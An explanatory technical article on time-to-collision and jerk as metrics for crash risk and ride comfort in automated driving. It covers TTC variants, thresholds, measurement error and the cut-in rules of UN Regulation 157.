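# Time-to-collision and jerk in automated driving: how the two metrics work and where they mislead

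## Why crash risk and ride comfort are measured indirectly

Crashes are too rare to count in the time a developer has, and no instrument records how comfortable a passenger feels. Engineers therefore judge how well a vehicle drives by two substitutes calculated from its motion, time-to-collision (TTC) and jerk. TTC is the time, in seconds, until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, in metres per second cubed. Engineers treat a low TTC as a sign of danger and a high jerk as a sign of discomfort, but a car can reach a very low TTC without hitting anything, and a passenger may not mind a sharp jerk.

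### Too few crashes to count

Comparing two versions of a driving system by counting the people each one hurts would take a long time, because injury crashes are rare. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026 (the figure for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77). Waymo's rate works out to one injury crash in about 1.5 million miles, which would take a motorist who drives 12,000 miles a year about 125 years to cover.

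Suppose Waymo's engineers finish a new version and want to know whether it has 20% fewer injury crashes than the old one. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, gave a formula for the miles needed:

$$n = \lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

Here λ₀ is the old rate per mile and λ₁ the new one. The two z values are 1.645, for 95% confidence that an apparent improvement is real, and 0.842, for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that exists. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles are needed for a car 20% better than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The same formula gives about 185 million miles when Waymo's own rate is the starting point. The fleet would need 46 weeks to cover that distance at 4 million miles a week, a pace Waymo gave in an earlier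 update, with every mile driven on the new version. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 3.5 billion miles, or nearly seventeen years at the same pace.

These figures understate the mileage needed. The formula treats the old rate as exactly known, and Kalra and Paddock point out that uncertainty in that rate increases the mileage. Waymo also counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 0.67 probably includes some that no software change could prevent. Deaths are rarer still. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports 1.19 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or one every 84 million miles.

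Highway engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars existed. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) gives the example of a junction without traffic lights that averages four crashes a year. Crash counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of their average, so an engineer needs about 100 crashes to estimate the true rate to within 20%, which takes 25 years at this junction.

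Shorter records can mislead badly. Among dozens of junctions that all have a true rate of four crashes a year, a few will record 16 or more in three years by chance. If the authority sprinkles those few with what the FHWA study calls "safety water", which has no effect, their crashes will still fall back towards four a year, and the water will seem to have worked. A developer who rewrites the software after a bad quarter can make the same mistake by crediting the rewrite for a better next quarter.

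### Events that stand in for crashes

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that stands in for crash counts and is computed from ordinary driving or near misses, which are more frequent than crashes. Much early work studied traffic conflicts, which FHWA defines as situations where road users come so close "that there is risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged". Researchers at General Motors began formal studies of conflicts in the late 1960s. Observers stood at junctions and watched for strong braking and swerving, and the main complaint against the method was that their judgements were subjective. TTC quantifies how close road users are to a collision. *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) traces it to John Hayward, who in 1972 proposed near misses as an alternative to accident records.

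How often the substitute event occurs relative to crashes depends on how it is defined. The FHWA study, which used software to find conflicts in simulated traffic, reported about 20,000 conflicts for each crash. A 2006 American study that recorded 100 cars in everyday use counted only "near-crashes", in which someone had to brake or steer close to the limits of the vehicle, and found about 30 for each crash. A loose definition yields plenty of data quickly, but most of the events it includes were never close to injuring anyone.

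A surrogate that occurs often is not necessarily trustworthy. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests from earlier work on near-crashes: the event should have causes similar to those of a crash, and the two should rise and fall together. The study, most of whose authors work at Google, applied the second test to hard braking. It compared ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia, one stretch of road at a time, with hard braking that Google's Android Auto system detected in September 2025. Eighteen times as many stretches had hard braking as had crashes. Stretches with more frequent hard braking also had more frequent crashes, even after the researchers allowed for road type, number of lanes and the presence of ramps.

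The strength of the link varied widely, however. The coefficient relating hard braking to crashes was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Hard braking identified the worse roads in both states, but the Virginia figure could not be used to predict crashes in California. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, similarly concludes that surrogate safety measures in general are reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating how large the risk is.

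Antonsson, whose company promotes a rival measure, entirely rejects hard braking as a sign of unsafe driving, because a driver can crash without braking hard and a skilled driver will brake hard when a child runs out between parked cars. Both points are right, but they don't contradict the Google study, which compared roads rather than drivers. If everybody brakes hard on a road, the road is probably bad, but the driver who brakes hardest may still be the best one there. Researchers who apply a surrogate for roads to drivers, or one for human drivers to software, therefore have to test it again.

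Researchers have many surrogate metrics to choose from. In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, a study with NHTSA funding, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) collected 33 metrics published between 1967 and 2022, including TTC and jerk. They applied the metrics to the same recordings of cars following other cars, some from normal motorway traffic and some from crashes and near misses. On a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), pairs of metrics averaged 0.65. Singh and colleagues consider this heavy disagreement, and they note that after half a century the field has still not agreed on a metric or set of metrics. Which of two vehicles looks safer can therefore depend on the metric chosen.

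### Comfort and an ordinary stop

Uncomfortable rides don't produce police reports, so researchers must either ask passengers about their comfort, with a questionnaire afterwards or a button to press during the ride, or infer it from how the car moved. Asking is more direct, but it is slow, and people differ. A stop that bothers someone who is reading may go unnoticed by someone who is watching the road. In a simulation, there are no passengers to ask. Motion data is available for every second of every drive, real or simulated, so engineers compute comfort from it and rely on passenger experiments to show that the computed figure matches what people feel.

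A stop at a traffic light illustrates all the quantities involved. A car approaches a red light at 15 metres per second (54 km/h, or about 34 mph). This is the ego vehicle, whose driving is being assessed. The lead vehicle, directly ahead in the same lane, is already stopped at the light, with its rear bumper 48 metres away. At this instant the time-to-collision (TTC) is 3.2 seconds.

The ego vehicle now brakes. Acceleration is the rate at which speed changes, and engineers call it deceleration when the speed is falling. A deceleration of 3 metres per second squared means that the car loses 3 metres per second of speed every second. The brakes take a moment to build up to that level, and a considerate driver also eases off the pedal before the car comes to rest:

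| Part of the stop | Speed (m/s) | Deceleration (m/s²) | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First second | 15 to 13.5 | rises from 0 to 3 | −3 |
| Next four seconds | 13.5 to 1.5 | steady at 3 | 0 |
| Last second | 1.5 to 0 | falls from 3 to 0 | +3 |

The stop takes six seconds and 45 metres, which leaves a gap of 3 metres to the lead vehicle. Jerk is negative while the braking builds up and positive while it fades. In the four seconds between, the car loses most of its speed, but jerk is zero because the deceleration is constant, and it would be zero at any constant deceleration. The car brakes at about 0.3 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²), which is firm but unremarkable. The 100-car study used 0.5 g as its guide for an emergency manoeuvre.

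If the driver instead keeps the same pressure on the pedal, the deceleration stays at 3 metres per second squared until the wheels stop, then drops to zero in perhaps a tenth of a second. The jerk is then 30 metres per second cubed, ten times as high as before, and passengers feel it as the lurch that throws them back into their seats. The peak deceleration is the same in both stops, and the stopping distances differ by about 12 centimetres. Jerk is worth measuring because an engineer who looked only at speed and deceleration would find the two stops almost identical.

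### The systems and the uses of the metrics

Three kinds of system can brake without the driver. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) rarely activates, and brakes only when it judges a collision to be imminent. By then the TTC is already short, and almost everyone would accept a harsh stop to avoid a crash. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has set and slows down to keep a distance from the lead vehicle. It makes small corrections for hours, so its smoothness matters, and the driver has to watch the road throughout. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, such as within one city. Its planner, the part of the software that chooses the path and speed for the next few seconds, has to handle both gentle stops at traffic lights and emergencies.

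People use TTC and jerk on such systems in three settings, the first of which is approving a vehicle for sale or for public roads. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. As Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains, the regulation relies on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer has to make that argument before there are crash statistics from millions of customers, so it relies heavily on evidence from simulation and test tracks. Surrogate safety measures are one way to score that evidence.

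Developers also use metrics to compare software versions. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo reviews each candidate release against twelve criteria. For one criterion, Waymo predicts a collision rate and checks whether the candidate does worse than earlier releases. The prediction pools actual collisions and near collisions with simulated ones, in which engineers replay an event to see how it could have ended. Reviewers also receive a "hillclimbing report" of frequently measured indicators that show whether a change has moved performance in the intended direction. Favarò and colleagues insist that no single criterion is sufficient.

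Academic benchmarks are often simpler. *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated traffic scenarios generated by language models, uses time-to-collision (TTC) as its main indicator of danger. It labels a run unsafe if its lowest TTC is below 0.5 seconds, near-miss if it is between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds, and safe if it is higher.

Developers can also use the metrics to train the software. A simulated drive loses points for low TTC and high jerk, and the training procedure adjusts the planner so that later drives lose fewer. Favarò and colleagues state that they do not mean their hillclimbing metrics as a cost function, the quantity that an optimisation procedure is designed to minimise. An engineer comparing two releases can replay the drives behind a surprising score and decide to disregard it. Training does not include this check, so it will reinforce any change that improves the score,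 including one that leaves the danger unchanged.

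## How time-to-collision is calculated

The time-to-collision (TTC) of 3.2 seconds at the start of the stop at the traffic light is the gap, 48 metres, divided by the closing speed, 15 metres per second. Closing speed is how fast the gap is shrinking:

$$\mathrm{TTC}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{d}{v_{\text{ego}}-v_{\text{lead}}} & \text{if } v_{\text{ego}}>v_{\text{lead}}\\[2ex]\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

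Here d is the distance from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the lead vehicle's rear bumper, and the two v terms are the vehicles' speeds. Tracking data often give the distance between the two front bumpers instead, so the analyst must subtract the lead vehicle's length. Forgetting to subtract the length of a 4.5-metre car adds 0.45 seconds to the TTC at a closing speed of 10 metres per second.

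### Hayward's scale of danger

In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) proposed replacing conflict observers' subjective judgements with a scale based on the time left until collision. As Davis, Hourdos and Xiong recount in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, Hayward plotted TTC against time and showed that it falls to a minimum, then rises after a road user takes evasive action. Hayward used the minimum TTC to measure how close the encounter had come to a collision.

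The stop at the traffic light produces a curve of this kind. TTC is 3.2 seconds when braking starts and 2.5 seconds one second later. It reaches its minimum of 1.4 seconds about four seconds into the stop, when the car is moving at 4.3 metres per second and the gap is about 6 metres. The car's speed then falls proportionally faster than the gap, so TTC rises, and it becomes infinite when the car stops.

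Hayward's definition assumes that both road users keep the same speed and heading, as does the one used by the European test programme Euro NCAP for emergency braking. The calculation gives the time left before a collision if neither reacts. Because road users do react, it has to be repeated at every instant.

### When the gap is not shrinking

Two cars travelling at the same speed in the same lane will not collide unless one changes speed, so they have no finite TTC. Some analysts leave TTC undefined in this case and others set it to infinity. *PAVE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset with over 100 hours of driving by production cars in automated mode, sets it to infinity whenever the ego vehicle is not the faster of the two, whether the gap is 5 metres or 500.

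Not every published formula distinguishes a closing gap from a widening one. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap by the absolute difference in speed. If the car in front is 30 metres ahead and pulling away at 10 metres per second, this formula still gives a TTC of 3 seconds. Ranjan and colleagues took their TTC values from a module built into the traffic simulator SUMO, but anyone who programmed the printed formula would record collision risks that did not exist.

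Infinite TTC values are also awkward to handle. At a gap of 30 metres, a closing speed of 0.1 metres per second gives a TTC of 300 seconds, but if the ego vehicle slows by just 0.1 metres per second, TTC becomes infinite. Inverse TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap, avoids this jump. It is about 0.003 per second in this example, zero when the speeds match and negative when the gap is opening. It rises as a collision gets nearer, and an analyst can average it over a drive without discarding any readings. However, "0.33 per second" means less to most people than "3 seconds", and inverse TTC goes to infinity as the gap closes to zero.

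### Allowing for acceleration

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second, 30 metres behind a lead vehicle travelling at 15. The closing speed is 10 metres per second and TTC is 3 seconds. Now the lead vehicle starts to brake at 3 metres per second squared. At that instant neither speed has changed, so TTC is still 3 seconds, but if the ego driver does nothing, the gap will close faster and faster:

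$$30 = 10t + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\,t^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{-10+\sqrt{10^2+2\cdot 3\cdot 30}}{3} \approx 2.2 \text{ seconds}$$

Contact comes about a quarter sooner than the plain formula predicts. This calculation, with a braking lead vehicle and a follower who holds speed, goes by the name of potential TTC. Modified TTC, which Ozbay and colleagues introduced in 2008, allows for acceleration by either vehicle:

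$$\mathrm{MTTC} = \frac{-\Delta v+\sqrt{\Delta v^2+2\,\Delta a\,d}}{\Delta a}$$

Δv is the closing speed and Δa is the ego vehicle's acceleration minus the lead vehicle's. If the ego vehicle in the example brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the lead vehicle holds its speed, the number under the square root is negative, so the equation has no solution. This means the ego vehicle is braking hard enough to avoid the collision, although plain TTC is still 3 seconds.

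Whether the acceleration term improves the prediction depends on how long the acceleration lasts. If a driver touches the brake for half a second, the formula treats the braking as continuing until impact. If the predicted time is long enough, it even has the lead vehicle stop and reverse. In *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) cite work by Richard van der Horst, who studied TTC for decades, for the view that assuming constant acceleration tends to make predictions less realistic. In *Criticality Metrics*, a catalogue of more than 40 metrics, Westhofen (2026) points to a demonstration in which potential TTC was more valid than plain TTC, but warns that potential TTC will trigger too many alarms. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) defend constant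 acceleration for heavy lorries, whose acceleration changes slowly. The assumption is most reliable over two or three seconds of braking that is already under way, and least reliable when a driver in dense traffic keeps switching between the accelerator and the brake.

### Collisions from the side

The formulas so far treat the road as a line, so they fail in a cut-in, where the other vehicle starts in the next lane and is not yet a lead vehicle. Two-dimensional TTC predicts where the outlines of both vehicles will be and finds the first moment they overlap.

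For example, an ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second and a car in the next lane at 20. Both are 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, their centre lines are 3.5 metres apart, and the other car is drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1 metre per second. If its rear bumper is 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front, the lengthwise gap closes after 2.4 seconds. By then the centre lines are only 1.1 metres apart, less than a car's width, so the ego vehicle runs into the back of the other car and TTC is 2.4 seconds.

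If the other vehicle's rear bumper is only 6 metres ahead, the lengthwise gap closes after 1.2 seconds, but the vehicles don't touch because their centre lines are still 2.3 metres apart. The ego vehicle starts to draw level, and after 1.7 seconds the sides touch. A one-dimensional calculation would give either infinity, because the ego vehicle's lane is empty, or 1.2 seconds, which is too early and assumes a rear-end collision instead of a side collision.

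An early version of this method, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023, assumes both vehicles point in the same direction. That is nearly true in a gentle motorway lane change but not in a sharp one, and a lorry's cab and trailer can point in different directions. Behera and colleagues corrected for the angles and treated the cab and trailer as separate outlines, then simulated lorries cutting in on a car. Their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, against 7 for the earlier version, and predicted the time of impact with about 20% less error. The test was small, but there is a clear geometrical reason for the earlier version's failures.

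*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of safety measures computed from roadside sensors, reports a 2024 finding by another team that the difference matters for cars too: one-dimensional values differ from higher-dimensional ones by roughly 20% even when TTC is below 1.5 seconds. The higher-dimensional calculation is better but needs more data, because the sensors have to supply each vehicle's heading and dimensions continuously.

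Moving the outlines in straight lines still predicts poorly at a junction, because a driver who is about to turn will slow down and curve away whether or not a cyclist is there. Johnsson and Laureshyn instead predict the motion from the tracks of other people who made the same manoeuvre with nobody in their way. Several tracks may fit, so the method can give several predictions, some with a collision and some without. A formula from earlier work averages the collision times, weighted by probability. If there is a 30% chance of a collision in 2 seconds and a 10% chance of one in 4 seconds, the combined TTC is (0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4) / 0.4, or 2.5 seconds. This figure leaves out the 60% chance of no collision, so the analyst has to report that separately.

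### Turning a drive into one number

A car that records TTC twenty times a second produces 12,000 values in ten minutes, and somebody comparing two software versions wants one. Hayward's minimum is the commonest choice, but it records only the worst instant. Other summaries are the mean and the share of time that TTC spends below a threshold. In 2001 Minderhoud and Bovy added two more, for which Westhofen gives these general forms:

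$$\mathrm{TET}=\int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t)\le\tau]\,dt \qquad \mathrm{TIT}=\int \mathbf{1}[\mathrm{TTC}(t)\le\tau]\,\bigl(\tau-\mathrm{TTC}(t)\bigr)\,dt$$

The symbol τ is the threshold, and the bracketed term with the bold 1 equals one while TTC is at or below it and zero otherwise. Time-exposed TTC (TET) therefore adds up the seconds spent below the threshold. Time-integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below it TTC fell, so its unit is seconds squared. The table applies all five summaries to three short drives, each with five readings one second apart, using a threshold of 3 seconds:

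| Readings (s) | Minimum (s) | Mean (s) | Share below 3 s | TET (s) | TIT (s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 60% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3.5, 2.9, 2.9, 2.9, 3.5 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 60% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 3.5, 3.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 20% | 1 | 1.5 |

For the drive in the top row, three readings are below 3 seconds, by 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5 seconds, which gives an exposed time of 3 seconds and an integrated value of 2.5 seconds squared. The middle drive has the same exposed time but was never close to danger. The minimum is the same for the top and bottom drives, and the mean is nearly the same for the middle and bottom drives. The mean also needs a rule for infinite readings, and that rule can introduce errors.

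Westhofen considers TIT a more accurate reflection of danger than TET because it keeps more of the information, but it can still give different drives the same value. Ten seconds at a TTC of 2.75 seconds produce a TIT of 2.5 seconds squared, as does the top row, where TTC fell to 1.5 seconds. Both measures grow with the duration of the drive, so a fair comparison divides them by that duration. TIT also depends on the interval between readings. If TTC changed linearly between the five readings in the top row, the exact integral would be 2.25 seconds squared rather than 2.5.

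For single encounters, Johnsson and Laureshyn favour the TTC at the moment a road user begins to brake or swerve, rather than the minimum TTC. The Swedish researcher Christer Hydén proposed this measure in 1977 under the name time-to-accident. Johnsson and Laureshyn argue that motion is fairly predictable up to that moment and hardly predictable after it, when people are reacting to danger and the minimum usually occurs. They attribute the minimum's popularity to convenience, since a computer can find the lowest number in a list far more easily than the start of an evasive action.

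One method for finding the start of an evasive action compares a road user's track with about 50 tracks of people who passed through the same junction unhindered. The evasive action begins when the road user's track no longer resembles any of them. The results agreed closely with the judgement of four experienced observers, but the method fails when an earlier encounter has already disturbed the road user's movement on arrival, and conflicts are more frequent in those cases.

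### Where the thresholds come from

Most published time-to-collision thresholds lie between 0.5 and 4 seconds. Much of the spread comes from researchers setting thresholds for different purposes and applying them to different moments.

Studies of traffic conflicts use low TTC thresholds to separate near misses from ordinary traffic. Westhofen lists 1 second, which goes back to Hayward, along with 1.22, 1.5 and 3 seconds from later work. Salah and colleagues describe 1.5 seconds as a common choice. The first urban version of the Swedish method of observing conflicts also classed an encounter as serious if TTC was below 1.5 seconds. However, Davis and colleagues explain that the Swedish observers took TTC at the start of the evasive action, whereas most recent studies use the minimum TTC.

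In the traffic light example, TTC was 3.2 seconds when the driver began to brake, so the original Swedish rule would not have counted the stop as a conflict. A study that applies the 1.5-second threshold to minimum TTC would count the same gentle stop as a conflict, because its minimum was 1.4 seconds.

The higher thresholds come from research on collision warnings, which have to leave a driver time to respond. Sultan and McDonald review this work in *Assessing The Safety Benefit of Automatic Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the early 2000s. In 1991, Van der Horst suggested 4 seconds as the boundary between safe and uncomfortable situations. The same year, another team found that drivers' ratings suggested 4 seconds was too short for a warning. In 1997, Hirst and Graham reported that a 3-second threshold gave fewer false alarms but missed some critical situations. A driving-simulator study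 of cars approaching the back of a queue found minimum TTCs of 3.5 seconds for unassisted drivers and 2.6 seconds for drivers with adaptive cruise control, and the lower figure raised safety concerns. Van der Horst and Hogema (1994), in *Time-to-Collision and Collision Avoidance Systems*, settled on 4.5 to 5 seconds, based partly on studies of driving in fog.

Sultan and McDonald also ran a track test in which six drivers followed a collapsible dummy car. The vehicle towing it braked at 0.65 to 0.95 g from 30, 45 and 60 miles per hour. The minimum TTC averaged 2.4 seconds. In all but two of the emergencies, the drivers began to respond while TTC was above 4 seconds, so a warning at 4 seconds would have come at least half a second too late to help them. A warning at 7 or 8 seconds would have come early enough, but Sultan and McDonald expected that threshold to cause so many false alarms that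 drivers would switch the system off. After the first emergency stop, the drivers were probably expecting trouble, so their early reactions are a poor guide to how inattentive drivers would react.

A warning threshold can give odd results when used to count dangers. Ranjan and colleagues applied a 4-second threshold to traffic that a trained model steered through a simulated junction, and recorded 1,047 encounters of concern among 1,026 vehicles. *Advancing Vision Zero Through Integrated Crash and Near Miss Diagnostics* analysed video from two American junctions in February 2026 using a much shorter threshold of 0.5 seconds, the value below which *AgentDrive* labels a run unsafe. A driver who has not reacted by then will probably be too late, so this threshold catches little besides real emergencies and leaves the analyst with few events to study.

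No fixed TTC threshold suits all speeds. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so the latest TTC at which it can start braking for a stationary obstacle is v/2a. At 6 metres per second squared, that is 1.25 seconds from 15 metres per second and 2.5 seconds from 30. *Time-to-collision as a measure for critical behaviour in traffic* reports a field experiment in which van der Horst told drivers to brake for a stationary object at the last moment they thought possible. TTC at the start of braking increased with speed, but less than this formula implies, so the drivers left themselves proportionally less room at higher speeds. The Swedish researchers had the same problem when they applied their 1.5-second rule for towns to rural junctions, and they had to add speed to the definition.

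### Errors in the gap and the speed

A threshold is only useful if the measured TTC is accurate enough to compare with it. When the errors in the gap and in the closing speed Δv are small and independent, they combine like this, with σ standing for the typical size of each error:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{TTC}}}{\mathrm{TTC}} \approx \sqrt{\left(\frac{\sigma_d}{d}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\sigma_{\Delta v}}{\Delta v}\right)^2}$$

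A measurement error distorts TTC more when it is large relative to the quantity being measured. With a 30-metre gap and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, an error of 0.5 metres per second shifts a TTC of 3 seconds by only about 0.15 seconds. In slow traffic, with a gap of 3 metres closing at 2 metres per second, the true TTC is 1.5 seconds, but the same error can produce any value from 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. The range extends further above the true value than below it because TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed.

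Closing speed is often less accurate than the gap measurement. A system that calculates it from successive positions divides a small difference by a short time. If each gap reading is typically off by 0.1 metres and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the resulting speed is typically off by about 1.4 metres per second. Engineers therefore filter the data first, for example with a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction from the earlier ones. Salah and colleagues warn that unfiltered readings from roadside laser scanners can cause real conflicts to be mistaken for noise, and vice versa.

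Some filters smooth each reading using later ones. This is harmless when analyzing a recording, but in a moving car it delays the TTC value. At a constant closing speed, TTC falls by one second every second, so a value that arrives 0.2 seconds late is 0.2 seconds too high.

The minimum TTC is especially sensitive to noise, because the lowest of thousands of readings is likely to be one with a large downward error. A longer drive has more chances for such an error, so it can score worse than a short one even if the driving was equally good. Analysts can reduce the problem by counting a low TTC only when it persists over several readings in a row, but they may then miss a real danger that lasted a fraction of a second.

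## How rules and tests use time-to-collision to judge braking

Regulators use time-to-collision (TTC) mainly to decide which crashes a vehicle should have avoided. The clearest example is *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping. An approved system does all the driving until it asks the driver to take over. It may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The 2023 version raised the maximum speed from the original 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

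### The cut-in limit in Regulation 157

When another vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if

$$\mathrm{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}} + 0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

Here v_rel is the closing speed. The regulation uses the TTC at the moment the outside of the intruding vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.

The first term is the latest TTC at which braking can still prevent the collision. For a stationary obstacle, this equals the ego vehicle's speed divided by twice its deceleration. The formula applies only if the other vehicle keeps its speed. The ego vehicle then has to lose only the closing speed, so v_rel replaces its own speed. The regulation sets the deceleration at 6 metres per second squared, twice the deceleration in the stop at the traffic light.

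| Closing speed (m/s) | Braking term (s) | TTC limit (s) | Gap at the limit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.18 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 2.02 | 40.3 |

Doubling the closing speed more than triples the gap at which the system becomes responsible for the crash, whereas a fixed TTC threshold would only double that gap.

An engineer could express the same limit as a required deceleration, the constant braking that would just avoid a collision. Required deceleration equals the closing speed divided by twice the TTC. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a TTC of 1.18 seconds, it is 4.2 metres per second squared. If the system does not brake for 0.35 seconds, TTC falls to 0.83 seconds and the required deceleration rises to 6 metres per second squared. The system must therefore avoid a collision in any cut-in where braking at that rate after a 0.35-second delay would be enough.

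The regulation doesn't explain the 0.35 seconds where it sets out the formula. The formula's terms were still open in February 2020, when Germany presented its motivation for the cut-in requirements to GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles (GRVA, *ALKS*, 2020). A draft EU rule from 2021 suggests where the number comes from. Its cut-in formula, quoted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021), has the same first term but spells out the rest as a reaction time plus half the time the brakes take to reach full force.

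Half is the right share because a braking force that builds up evenly averages half its final value. A car whose brakes take 0.5 seconds to build up therefore travels almost exactly as far as one whose brakes do nothing for 0.25 seconds and then apply full force at once. If the 0.35 seconds in Regulation 157 also consists of reaction time plus half the build-up time, a 0.5-second build-up would leave 0.1 seconds for the system to react. The EU draft and Regulation 157 probably use the same constants, since Elli and Weast give 2.5 seconds as the highest limit under the EU draft, for a car at 100 km/h and a vehicle cutting in at 5 km/h, and the Regulation 157 formula produces the same figure.

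### Cut-ins outside the formula

The formula applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tyre reaches the 0.3-metre point, which excludes the most abrupt cut-ins. A car 1.8 metres wide, driving in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, has to move 1.15 metres sideways to reach that point. At a steady 1 metre per second, this takes 1.15 seconds, so the formula applies. Above about 1.6 metres per second, the car gets there in less than 0.72 seconds, and the system no longer has to avoid the crash under the formula.

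The formula also doesn't cover a driver who brakes while cutting in, because it assumes a constant speed. In these cases the system still has to reduce the risk, and a general clause with no numerical threshold forbids it to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

Elli and Weast call the 30-centimetre point arbitrary. They argue that it leaves common dangerous situations uncovered, and that a system using the other vehicle's sideways speed could recognise a cut-in much earlier. They worked for Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye, which promotes a rival set of safety formulas, but their objection is sound. The regulation separately calls for "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that are cutting in, but doesn't specify how much.

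For a lead vehicle that brakes, Regulation 157 sets a minimum time headway, which is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed, rather than using TTC. A TTC limit would allow the ego vehicle to follow at any distance as long as the speeds matched. At 60 km/h a car must keep a headway of 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, and from that distance it must avoid a collision even if the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can.

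The headway is long enough to make this possible. If the lead vehicle brakes at 10 metres per second squared, about the most that ordinary tyres allow, it stops in 13.9 metres, so the ego vehicle has 40.6 metres to stop in, including the headway. The ego vehicle needs 29 metres if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared after 0.35 seconds. Above 60 km/h, the regulation uses the minimum distances in each country's traffic law.

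### Two model drivers

UN Regulation 157 uses a "competent and careful human driver" as the standard for whether a crash was preventable. An annex describes two computer models of such a driver, and authorities may take guidance from either. The assessor runs a model through a simulated encounter. If the model crashes, the crash counts as unpreventable by human standards, although according to the regulation an automated system may be able to avoid some of these crashes.

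One model, the threshold driver, represents a driver who ignores a car in the next lane until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of that lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to move to the brake. After that, the driver brakes as soon as TTC is below 2 seconds and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 metres per second squared) in 0.6 seconds.

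The 2-second threshold was generous under the original speed limit of 60 km/h but is less so now. Allowing for the time the brakes take to build up force, a driver who waits for a TTC of 2 seconds can lose at most about 26 metres per second of closing speed. An ego vehicle travelling at 130 km/h closes on a vehicle that pulls out at 30 km/h at about 28 metres per second, so this driver will hit it however early its movement was visible.

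The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed it in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). The paper argues that models which either do nothing or brake fully leave out defensive driving, in which a person slows down gently to avoid an emergency. The fuzzy driver begins by calculating two distances, in metres:

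$$d_{\text{safe}} = 0.75\,v_{\text{ego}}+\frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2\times 4}-\frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2\times 7}+2$$

$$d_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.75\,v_{\text{ego}}+\frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2}{2\times 6}-\frac{v_{\text{other}}^2}{2\times 7}$$

The model calculates a safe and an unsafe distance by comparing how far each vehicle would travel if the one ahead suddenly braked to a standstill at 7 metres per second squared. In both cases, the ego vehicle reacts after 0.75 seconds. It then brakes comfortably, at 4 metres per second squared, in the safe case and at its maximum of 6 in the unsafe case. The model subtracts a 2-metre margin from the actual gap and compares the result with the two distances. The "proactive" score is 0 above the safe distance and 1 below the unsafe distance, and it changes linearly in between. The driver brakes at the score multiplied by 4 metres per second squared.

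A second, "critical" score assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, as TTC does. It takes over when comfortable braking is no longer enough, and raises the braking from 4 towards 6 metres per second squared. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) implements the fuzzy driver with the same parameters. It notes that if the ego vehicle is already braking hard enough to be slower than the other by the end of the reaction time, the safe and unsafe distances coincide and the score jumps straight from 0 to 1.

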